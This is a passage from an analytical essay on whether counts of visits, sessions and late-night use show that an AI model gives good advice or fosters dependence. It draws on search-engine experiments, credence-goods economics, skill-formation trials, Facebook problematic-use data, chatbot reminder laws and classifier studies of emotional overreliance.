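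Other obstacles to leaving have no such benefit. A seven-day wait for an export may have good security reasons, but it doesn't improve anybody's answers. An employee doesn't get better advice because only an administrator can release her files, either. A user who stays with an assistant worth 3 because obstacles like these deter her from switching to one worth 4 may visit just as often as the novelist does.

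## When does good advice reduce the number of visits?

Lock-in can keep visits up after a service has stopped being the best one. Good advice can do the opposite, because someone who gets a clear answer may not have to ask again. It can also bring more visits, and it helps to see why by splitting a month's visits into three parts:

visits = needs × share of needs brought to the assistant × visits per need

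Nadia, another invented person, has just opened a café. In a typical month she has 20 questions she can't answer herself, about wages, hygiene rules and suppliers. She takes half of them to an assistant and the rest to a friend in the trade, and each one she takes to the assistant needs two visits to settle. That makes 20 visits. Here is how they might change:

| Advice | Needs | Share brought | Visits per need | Visits |
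|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Better, and she learns from it | 15 | 0.8 | 1 | 12 |
| Better, and she takes on more work | 25 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Worse | 20 | 0.5 | 3 | 30 |

If the assistant explains things well, some of her questions stop coming up, and she trusts it with more of the rest. But equally good advice might give her the confidence to start catering for weddings, which raises new questions. The bad adviser gets the most visits because she has to keep going back. But if she eventually gave up on it and brought it only a fifth of her questions, her visits would fall to 20 × 0.2 × 3 = 12, the same number as for the adviser who taught her something.

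All three parts seem to change in practice. In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers compared their work with and without AI. With AI, they searched documentation and forums much less and talked problems through with colleagues less, so they probably now ask the assistant questions they used to take elsewhere. They also lost track more often of what their own code was supposed to do, a new need that the assistant helped create. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real coding sessions, describes developers asking the assistant how their software worked instead of reading the code.

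In those sessions, reports that something had failed were the second most common type of message, and they were often as short as "still not working". *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) compares the ways programming students used AI help. The students differed less in their scores than in how often they submitted code. Those who went through repeated rounds of bug fixing submitted most often, and those who asked only once submitted least. Most repeated attempts happen within a single session, but they become extra visits when someone stops for the night and tries again in the morning.

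### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results. Those users each made over 10 per cent more distinct queries, and Bing earned over 30 per cent more revenue from each of them. They had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better beside the poor results. Microsoft judged Bing's progress partly by its share of all searches and by revenue, so by those measures the bug was a great success. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to a shop that raises its prices and does well until its customers go elsewhere.

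To find a better measure, they split queries into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here ended after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users could not show which version was better, because the experimenters decided how many people saw each one. Queries per session were ambiguous, since more queries might mean that people were struggling and fewer might mean that they had given up. The team therefore aimed to increase sessions per user, because "satisfied users will come more". OpenAI relies on the same defence of return visits. That assumption was fairly reasonable for a search engine, because unhappy users could try a rival in seconds.

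If each of Nadia's visits was a separate session, her bad adviser would still have ranked first on sessions per user. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. Nadia's tasks are the needs she brings to the assistant, however many visits each takes. She brings 10 now, 12 with one good adviser, 25 with the other, and 10 with the bad one. Counting tasks would therefore rank both good advisers above the bad one.

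Even a perfect count of tasks would not show why her needs had changed. If an adviser taught her so well that she had only 8 questions left, and settled all of them, that adviser would score lower than the bad one. If an assistant did her paperwork without explaining it, she might forget how to do things she used to manage alone, and her needs might rise to 25. The count would be the same if her needs had risen because she was busy catering for weddings.

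### Satisfied people who leave no trace

Search engines also had users who left once they got what they wanted, but had generally treated a search without a click as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that someone who searches for the weather can read the forecast on the results page and put the phone away. They called it good abandonment when the results page met a person's need without a click or another search.

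Three researchers sampled 3,600 Google searches from the United States, Japan and China, made during one week in 2008, that were followed by no click and no further search within 24 hours. They judged for themselves whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. They thought this was at least possible for 19 per cent of the searches on Japanese computers, 55 per cent of those on American phones, and shares in between for the other groups. These figures are upper limits on the share of searches that were actually answered. Among the searches that an ideal page might have answered, the researchers judged that Google's actual page had clearly or possibly met the need in 56 per cent of cases on computers and 70 per cent on phones.

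One person in the sample searched for the value of a dollar in pounds, and the answer was at the top of the page. Another searched for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, and the page didn't have it. Neither search was followed by any further activity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't know what people needed or whether they got it, so they relied on their own judgment. Seven years later, *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) still described good abandonment as hard to predict.

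An assistant's log has the same gap. In the invented April log, the owner of account 3318 sent one message and never came back. That person might have wanted a taxi fare too.

### The teacher and the mechanic

Some professionals try to make themselves unnecessary. A driving instructor wants the pupil to pass and stop booking lessons, and a therapist treating Owen's fear about his heart would hope that he eventually needed no more appointments. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) describes the teaching version, scaffolding, in which a teacher gives support and withdraws it as the learner improves. This withdrawal, or "fading", is difficult for both human teachers and AI because it is hard to know when a learner is ready.

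A mechanic may have the opposite incentive. Most drivers can tell whether the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Economists call such services credence goods, a term introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). The customer has to rely on the seller both to diagnose the problem and to fix it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that the worry about having bought something unnecessary remains after the customer has paid.

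*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites some evidence that the worry is justified. By one American government estimate, more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. In Switzerland, ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

They then ran an experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers under different market rules. Each buyer had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. The market worked much better when sellers had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received, or recognise sellers they had dealt with before, made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers who were free to provide too little treatment often did so.

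The result about recognising sellers matters most here. Return visits reward good service only if customers remember who treated them badly and stay away. Buyers in this experiment could do that, but it had little effect on how well the market worked. They could even see when a treatment had failed, which many people can't do with advice.

Many customers of AI companies pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, and every extra answer adds to the company's computing costs, so an unnecessary visit is worth less to the company than an unnecessary repair is to a garage. But the company gains when people renew, and it may use return rates to choose between versions of its model. This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. Microsoft's bad search results came from a bug, but a team choosing between versions by queries and revenue would have chosen the one with the bug.

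An assistant's advice is more of a credence good for some users than for others. Ruth can look up the official tax guidance, and for months she did, but Owen has no way to judge how much reassurance is enough. Programmers may be moving from Ruth's position towards Owen's. *Programming by Chat* warns that when developers also rely on the assistant to verify its own code, there may be no other check on whether that code is correct.

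### Doing the work and keeping the need

An assistant can do a job so well that the person doesn't learn to do it and still needs help the next time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half of them had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

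According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest for questions about finding and fixing errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors while working and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

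Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
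| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The number of questions is a poor guide to learning. The programmers who kept asking for fixes sent between 5 and 15 queries and scored worst. But the two who scored best worked almost the same way as those who had the assistant write everything, except that they asked it more questions afterwards. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in scores may reflect the people rather than how they used it.

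Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the tasks and did not track who asked for help later. We can therefore only infer from their result that delegation keeps people coming back. The inference is a small one, since someone who never learned to fix errors in Trio will presumably want help with the next error.

A larger set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), tested how people perform after losing AI help. Participants worked on fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved fewer of these three problems (57 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had it) and skipped more. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too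 few of the earlier problems, and the AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion.

A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap was smaller, with AI users solving 71 per cent of the problems and people without AI solving 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The loss was mostly among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. Again, people chose whether to ask for answers or hints.

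People may not notice that they have learned little. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better with AI than they later did alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI help improved people's play in a game but gave them no reliable advantage when they later played without it. Yet they rated their unaided performance more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. A user who says "I could do this without it" may be wrong, and the log can't show how well they would do alone.

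### Tutors that hold back

Companies can design an assistant to leave people more capable. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT that asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) quotes the company's aim of helping students "learn something — not just finish something".

The best-known trial of this approach involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot and others with a tutor that gave hints, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the chatbot improved practice results by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. When the researchers took both away, students who had used the chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had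 never had AI, while the tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

Later results are more encouraging, and show that AI help doesn't always leave people needing more of it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a small, exploratory trial in which Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi compared AI tutoring with human tutoring for 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils tutored by the AI solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam and found that an AI tutor helped them learn without making them read less.

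Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a programming tutor that adjusts its help during a conversation. Suppose a learner is writing a fare calculator and can't decide whether a surcharge comes before or after a discount. The tutor first names the decision and points to where the answer can be found. If that doesn't work, it gives a specific hint, and then it works through a similar case. It makes the decision itself only after trying all three. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest form of help.

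Hou and colleagues compared the adjusting tutor with one that answered everything and one that only asked questions, and 131 adults used all three. The adjusting tutor was less frustrating than the one that only asked questions. It also resorted to giving the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen compared with one in six. The researchers did not test what people could do afterwards without a tutor, so we don't know whether they still needed it.

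An assistant that holds back help can also drive people away. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's guardrails when they had the option. Visits to a strict tutor might fall because its students have learned the material or because they now get the answers from an ordinary chatbot. Similarly, if Nadia visits less, she may need less help or may be bringing a smaller share of her needs to the assistant.

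In a trial in Chile, Gallegos (2026), *Guidance Over Adoption*, gave econometrics students an AI study assistant and randomly encouraged some of them to use it before an exam. The encouraged students used it more but did no better in the course. Because the encouragement was randomised, this is unusually clean evidence that extra use can come without extra benefit. A second randomised intervention guided how students used the assistant, and this did help them learn, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*.

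### Needs that come back by themselves

Most people aren't students, and most of their needs can't be met by learning something once. The weather changes every day, tax rules change every year, and a patient cured by a good doctor can fall ill again. Many of the searches that Li and colleagues classed as good abandonment were for recurring needs, such as forecasts and share prices. Someone who gets a quick, correct forecast will probably use the same service tomorrow. People with recurring needs may well visit a good adviser more often than a bad one, because they take a larger share of those needs to the good one.

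This is right, so we can't treat fewer visits as the mark of a good assistant. Many people are also happy never to learn to do the task themselves. Someone who only wants a piece of code loses nothing they care about by asking again next week. Ruth would gain little from memorising rules that will change in April.

But a need can recur for different reasons. Someone may check the forecast every morning because it changes, while Owen keeps asking about the same scan because the last answer didn't settle anything. A programmer may ask about the same kind of error every week because her projects keep changing or because she has never had to understand it. All of these people appear in the log as regular users.

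A rise in visits can therefore suggest better or worse advice, depending on the service. Suppose an analyst thinks a change to a weather assistant is equally likely to have improved it or made it worse. She expects visits to rise after 80 per cent of improvements and 30 per cent of changes that make it worse. If visits rise, the chance that the change was an improvement goes up from 50 to 73 per cent. For a maths tutor, she might reasonably expect visits to rise after 30 per cent of improvements, because pupils who understand the material need less help, and after 60 per cent of changes that make it worse. The same rise would then lower the chance of an improvement from 50 to 33 per cent. These percentages are invented, and an analyst would have to estimate real ones from something other than the visits. Without those estimates, a change in visits is not evidence that the advice got better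 or worse.

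## How well do counts and timings pick out people whose use troubles them?

Researchers can test how much usage logs reveal about people by asking them how their use is going and comparing the answers with the logs. The clearest example is a study of Facebook rather than an AI assistant. For *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Cheng, Burke and Davis surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 and paired their answers with server logs from the previous four weeks. All three worked at Facebook, which gave them access to the logs.

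### The Facebook study

Cheng and colleagues called a person's Facebook use problematic if the person reported both harm and trouble with control or preoccupation. Harm meant that Facebook hurt their relationships "very much", greatly hurt their work or school performance, had a very negative effect on their life, or very often or always cost them sleep. Trouble with control or preoccupation meant that they had little or no control over their time on Facebook, or were very or extremely concerned about missing posts. The researchers required both because someone who stays up late on Facebook by choice may not have a problem.

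By this definition, 3.1 per cent of American Facebook users had problematic use. The researchers describe that as an upper bound, because stricter definitions require more symptoms, and they avoid the word "addiction" because a survey can't diagnose one. A person who worries a lot about missing posts can meet their definition without feeling any loss of control. The definition also counts lost sleep as a harm, which builds in some connection between problematic use and late-night use.

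The study compared these troubled users with untroubled users of similar age, gender, number of friends and length of membership:

| Measure | Troubled users, compared with the others | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 21.6% more | 0.28 |
| Number of sessions | 13.5% more | 0.16 |
| Number of different hours of the day with a session | more | 0.24 |
| Share of sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. | larger | 0.16 |
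| Share of notifications they responded to | larger | 0.18 |
| Messages sent | 62.7% more | 0.20 |
| Temporarily deactivated their account | 2.6 times as likely | 0.16 |
| Rating of how valuable their time on Facebook was | 9.1% higher | 0.24 |

Troubled users come back to Facebook more often, and they also say they get more out of it. Cheng and colleagues think it more likely that the same use has good and bad sides than that troubled users are justifying the habit to themselves. People making excuses would probably also have rated their interactions on Facebook as more meaningful than other users did, and troubled users did not. If Cheng and colleagues are right, an analyst could correctly infer from frequent visits that people value a service and still miss that they are losing sleep or a relationship because of it.

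Troubled users spent a smaller share of their time on the News Feed and a larger share looking at profiles, and they sent more messages per hour, which doesn't fit the usual picture of someone scrolling for hours. People who had been through a breakup in the past two months were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use. A breakup could easily lead someone both to send more messages and to report problematic use, but the study can't show whether it did.

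Time spent is also an unreliable guide to which groups report more problems. Women in the survey spent 16 per cent more time on Facebook than men, but men were 1.4 times as likely to report a problem.

### What an effect size of 0.16 means

A study of 20,505 people can detect differences too small to be of much use for judging any one person. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals are spread around the average. If untroubled users averaged 100 sessions in four weeks, troubled users would average 113.5, and an effect size of 0.16 would imply a standard deviation of about 84. People within each group would commonly differ by several times the 13.5-session gap between the groups.

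If session counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen troubled user has a 54.5 per cent chance of having more sessions than a randomly chosen untroubled one, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The figure is Φ(0.16/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

Now suppose that a company wants to flag people who may need help, and sets a cutoff that catches the busiest tenth of its untroubled users. Because troubled users are slightly busier, the same cutoff catches 13.1 per cent of them. How many of the flagged people are troubled also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among users in general. For 10,000 users and a base rate of 3.1 per cent, the result is:

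| | Troubled | Untroubled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 969 | 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 269 | 8,721 | 8,990 |
| Total | 310 | 9,690 | 10,000 |

Only 4.0 per cent of the flagged group are troubled, compared with 3.1 per cent of all users. The company would needlessly bother 969 people and miss 269 of the 310 who are troubled.

The bell curve can't be exactly right, because an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 84 would mean that about one person in eight had fewer than zero sessions. But a log-normal curve, which is skewed and stays above zero, gives 4.1 per cent with the same averages and spread, so the choice of curve matters little here. A stricter cutoff also works poorly. If it is set so that only the busiest hundredth of untroubled users exceed it, 4.6 per cent of the people it flags are troubled, and it misses more than 98 per cent of troubled users.

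Other measures do somewhat better. The table below applies the same cutoff, the top tenth of untroubled users, to signals of different strengths:

| Signal | d | Chance that a troubled user scores higher than an untroubled one | Troubled users caught | Flagged users who are troubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 0.16 | 54.5% | 13% | 4.0% |
| Total time | 0.28 | 57.8% | 16% | 4.8% |
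| Six measures combined | 0.50 | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5% |
| An imaginary, very strong signal | 2.00 | 92.1% | 76% | 19.6% |

The third row combines time, sessions, hours of the day, late-night use, responses to notifications and deactivation as if they were independent, but someone with more sessions will usually spend more time as well, so the real figure is probably lower. The last row describes a signal far better than any in the study, and four out of five people it flagged at this cutoff would still be untroubled. This is because untroubled users outnumber troubled ones by 31 to 1, so even a small share of them is a lot of people.

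The most worrying kinds of use may be even rarer among chatbot users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If sessions were as weakly related to attachment as they are to problematic Facebook use, about one in 500 flagged users would show these signs.

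In notes on a later study with a broader definition of problematic use, Facebook said it was trying to find behaviours that go with self-reported problems, not to predict which people had them. It also pointed out that more active people get more notifications to respond to. This is a good objection to counting responses, but it has less force against the result in Cheng and colleagues' study, which concerned the share of notifications that people responded to.

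### Leaving and coming back

Deactivating an account has the same effect size as the number of sessions, 0.16, but it is much better evidence. Troubled users were 2.6 times as likely to have done it, so among people who deactivated their accounts and returned within the four weeks, the share who are troubled should be about

(0.031 × 2.6) / (0.031 × 2.6 + 0.969) = 7.7 per cent

This is nearly twice the share among users flagged for frequent sessions. The effect size is still small because it is calculated across all users, and hardly any of them deactivate. A d of 0.16 and a ratio of 2.6 suggest that only 1 or 2 per cent of untroubled users had deactivated, and perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of troubled ones. Deactivation is therefore a stronger sign of trouble than frequent sessions, but it misses at least 95 per cent of troubled users.

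Closing and reopening an account is also worth taking seriously for a better reason than the arithmetic. A visit alone doesn't reveal its motive, but someone who closes an account and reopens it a week later has tried to prevent their own visits and then made them anyway. The smokers who tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette over their limit were doing something similar. If Owen deleted his assistant on Sunday night and reinstalled it on Tuesday, that would be a fairly strong hint that he was struggling to stop asking about his heart. A session log would show only a Monday without sessions, much like Ruth's day off, so an analyst would also need a record of the deletion.

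Deactivating an account is only a hint that someone's use troubles them. Some people deactivate to get through an exam and come back afterward, as planned. When Facebook asked people why they were deactivating, troubled and untroubled users gave similar reasons. The study also missed anyone who had left and stayed away, because people had to be on Facebook to see the survey. They may have included the most troubled users, or those who dealt with the trouble best.

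### Pairing ChatGPT histories with questionnaires

These numbers may not carry over from feeds to assistants. In the month-long ChatGPT trial run with OpenAI, people who chose to use the chatbot more also reported more problematic use, but a small group of very heavy users stood out. Two studies from 2026 have since compared people's questionnaire answers with chat histories they donated. Each study looked at something that might make a person vulnerable to dependence, but neither measured dependence directly.

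In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attachment styles, people's usual ways of relating to those close to them. People high in attachment anxiety fear being abandoned and want a lot of reassurance. People high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness and prefer to rely on themselves. The researchers surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 short messages from the 105 who supplied usable histories.

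Anxiously attached people were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT and trusted its information more, but they did not send noticeably more messages. The correlation between attachment anxiety and the number of messages was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For attachment avoidance, it was 0.08. Attachment anxiety was more closely related to wording. Anxiously attached people used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31) and more words such as "I" and "me" (0.28), even though most of the messages the researchers read from these users were about homework and technical problems.

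This doesn't show that message counts are useless. With 105 people, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.24. An effect size of 0.16, like the one for sessions on Facebook, corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.08, so this study would probably have missed it. Its design also made a relationship harder to find. It left out light users by recruiting only people who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in two weeks. The histories also covered anything from three months to three years, so some people may have more messages simply because they signed up earlier.

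The anxiously attached users were not significantly more worried about relying on ChatGPT too much. Perhaps their reliance was not a problem. If it was, neither the message count nor a survey that asked only whether people were concerned would have detected it.

A larger study, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), found that timing can be more informative than volume. The researchers collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also completed a standard questionnaire about recent depression symptoms. About a quarter of them (195) scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms.

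| | Fewer symptoms | Moderate or worse symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 571 | 195 |
| Median number of conversations | 106 | 101 |
| Median number of active months | 13 | 11 |
| Share of conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

The number of conversations is useless here, and if anything it points the wrong way. Late-night use has an effect size of 0.36, larger than anything in the Facebook table, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and other characteristics. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a randomly chosen person with moderate symptoms would have the larger late-night share about 60 per cent of the time. (A classifier trained on the wording of people's messages managed 59 per cent.)

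How useful that is again depends on the base rate. In this sample, a cutoff that flagged the top tenth of people with fewer symptoms would give a flagged group in which about 38 per cent had moderate symptoms, compared with 25 per cent of the whole sample. If a problem affected 3.1 per cent of people, an equally strong signal would give a flagged group in which 5.4 per cent were affected.

Sehgal and colleagues list shift work, caring for someone, insomnia and ordinary differences in routine as possible explanations for late-night use, alongside loneliness and anxious brooding, and they can't separate these with their data. They advise against using chat histories to screen people for depression. Depression is also different from dependence, and talking to ChatGPT at two in the morning may be the most sensible option a depressed person has at that hour.

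Two smaller results support this. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) divided 467 users of AI companions into five profiles and found clear differences in loneliness between some of them. Average weekly use had no significant relationship with loneliness once the profiles were taken into account, but the result was close to the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.063), so a weak relationship may well exist. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults about their own dependence on AI and found that their accounts did not match measures based on time. This is as much a problem for questionnaires as for logs, because if people's own sense of dependence doesn't match the scales researchers use, it isn't obvious which of the two a log should predict.

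### Reminders that run on a clock

Companies and lawmakers have nevertheless settled on time as a trigger, because every service already records it. OpenAI's break reminders, announced in August 2025, appear during long ChatGPT sessions. Two governments have made reminders compulsory for some chatbots:

| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Senate Bill 243 | Interim measures on human-like AI interaction services |
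| Trigger | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | Every two hours of continuous use |
| Who gets the reminder | Users the company knows to be minors | Users of any age |
| Content | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Watch how long you have been using this |
| Main exclusions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help | Customer service, question answering, work and study tools, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction |
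| Status in late 2026 | Signed in October 2025 and part of state law | In force since 15 July 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. CalMatters (2025) names ChatGPT as an example of a service the law covers. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version would have required notices to all users at least every three hours. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The final law kept timed notices but dropped the rule on rewards, which addressed a possible cause of compulsive use.

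From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many break reminders they sent, so the required reports won't show whom the reminders reach. California has since moved towards firmer limits. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills on children's internet use that includes limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

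China's rules treat time and dependence as separate matters. Under Article 18, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, a provider that finds a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction must display a prominent reminder that an AI is generating the replies. Separately, it must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the article as if the two-hour reminder applied only to users who show signs of dependence. The translated text has no such condition, and neither does Just Security's description, which says the reminder applies regardless of age.

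The measures don't specify what counts as a sign of dependence, so companies are left to decide, which is the hard part. A company could use session length for this too, but the two duties would then be largely the same.

A timer for continuous use seems a poor way to identify the troubled users in the Facebook study. They spent 21.6 per cent more time on Facebook and had 13.5 per cent more sessions, so their average session was only about 7 per cent longer (1.216/1.135 = 1.07). Most of the extra time came from opening Facebook more often. If compulsive use of an assistant looks similar, a two-hour timer will miss most of it. Owen might ask about his heart twelve times in a day, for five minutes each time, without setting off a timer. Ruth would set off the Chinese timer on any long evening before a tax deadline, if the rules covered her assistant.

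They probably don't, since hers is a work tool. Owen's may be exempt too, because he is asking a factual question, though a company might have to decide whether his fear makes the exchange emotional. Teresa's evening conversations are the most likely to be covered. She would get a reminder if she talked for more than two hours, but neither rule defines how long a pause must be to end continuous use.

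The best argument for timers is that they don't need to be accurate. A reminder takes up only a second or two of an untroubled user's time, so showing it to 969 people who don't need it may be justified if it also reaches 41 who do, provided that it helps them, which is a separate question. Timers also spare companies from reading anyone's conversations. The argument doesn't hold for more serious responses. Suspending an account or telling a relative would be hard to defend on evidence that is wrong 96 per cent of the time. The Chinese measures seem broadly consistent with this. They require only a reminder for suspected dependence, and reserve calls to a guardian or emergency contact for serious financial loss or a clear threat to someone's life or health.

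## What does reading the conversations add?

A usage log might show that Owen opened his assistant twelve times in a day. The transcripts would show that he asked about the same scan each time, and perhaps that on the ninth visit he wrote that he had promised himself to stop. That statement would be better evidence of compulsive use than the number of visits. Paying people to read every transcript would be too expensive for any company, so researchers use language models to look for similar statements.

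### From messages to labels

Researchers first define each sign they are looking for, including what doesn't count as one. They give a model the definition and part of a conversation, and ask whether the sign is there. They then compare the model's answers with the judgments of people who read the same text.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, drawn from earlier research, and 35 "relational harms", which are bad outcomes that arise within or through someone's relationship with an AI. Together, the lists make up the Taxonomy of Relational Risks. Because the lists are separate, the researchers can check how often the behaviours and harms occur together instead of assuming that they do.

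They applied the lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Between three and five of the researchers labelled each conversation and kept the labels that most of them agreed on. They then tested how well language models could find the 14 behaviours. The table shows half of the behaviours, and its last column gives the best F1 score any model achieved. F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

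| Behaviour | What counts | Messages | Conversations | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | Telling the AI about personal matters such as family, health or money | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a real companion | Calling it a friend or partner, or worrying about its feelings | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Deferring to its judgment | Letting it settle what to feel or a weighty personal question | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
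| Distress about losing it | Fear or grief about losing it, or about changes to it | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Calling it irreplaceable | Saying that it understands or supports the user as no person does | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Needing other people less | Saying that it reduces the wish for human company | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Compulsive return | Reporting trouble cutting down, and returning despite trying to stop or knowing the cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |

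None of these behaviours is defined by how often someone visits, and some are more worrying than others. Teresa shares her private life with her assistant every evening, as many people would with a friend.

### Many signs, fewer harms

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2 per cent), and observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5 per cent). Even if all 12 were among the 72, the other 60 contained a sign of overreliance but no observable harm.

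The gap exists partly because the list of behaviours is broad. A single message is enough to count, and the researchers' example of sharing private life is someone mentioning that their parents have been fighting and it has been hard. Half of the 72 conversations had four or fewer flagged messages, while five contained 61 per cent of all flagged messages. Nguyen and colleagues don't treat any one behaviour as proof of overreliance, and are more concerned when several recur together. So it would be wrong to report that 63.2 per cent of these users relied on AI too much.

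The other reason is that the text may not show the harm. The researchers counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so a man who had stopped seeing his friends would count only if he mentioned it. But they also counted some fairly small harms. The most common was negative emotion, such as when one man was upset because Replika responded to the news of his wife's affair by asking his name. The share of people seriously harmed could therefore be higher or lower than 10.5 per cent.

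Some of the overlap between the two lists also comes from how the researchers drew them up. The harms include "dependency" and "attachment", which account for 24 of the 117 instances of harm, so it isn't surprising that emotional dependence on the AI often appeared alongside harm. On these figures, a sign of overreliance is a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but even a careful reader would find no harm in most conversations with such a sign.

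### How well models find the signs

For each of the 14 behaviours, the researchers used three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) to classify whether a message showed it. The models also received up to five messages before and five after. In some versions of the test, they received seven labelled examples from other users as well. The researchers called a result satisfactory if F1 was at least 0.70 and the average score for detecting the behaviour's presence and absence was at least 0.80.

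Twelve of the 14 behaviours met this standard in at least one configuration. That is encouraging, but choosing the best of many configurations on the same messages makes the results look better than they would on new ones. Some scores also rest on very few people. One model scored perfectly at identifying messages in which users said the AI made them feel less alone, but there were only seven of these, from four conversations.

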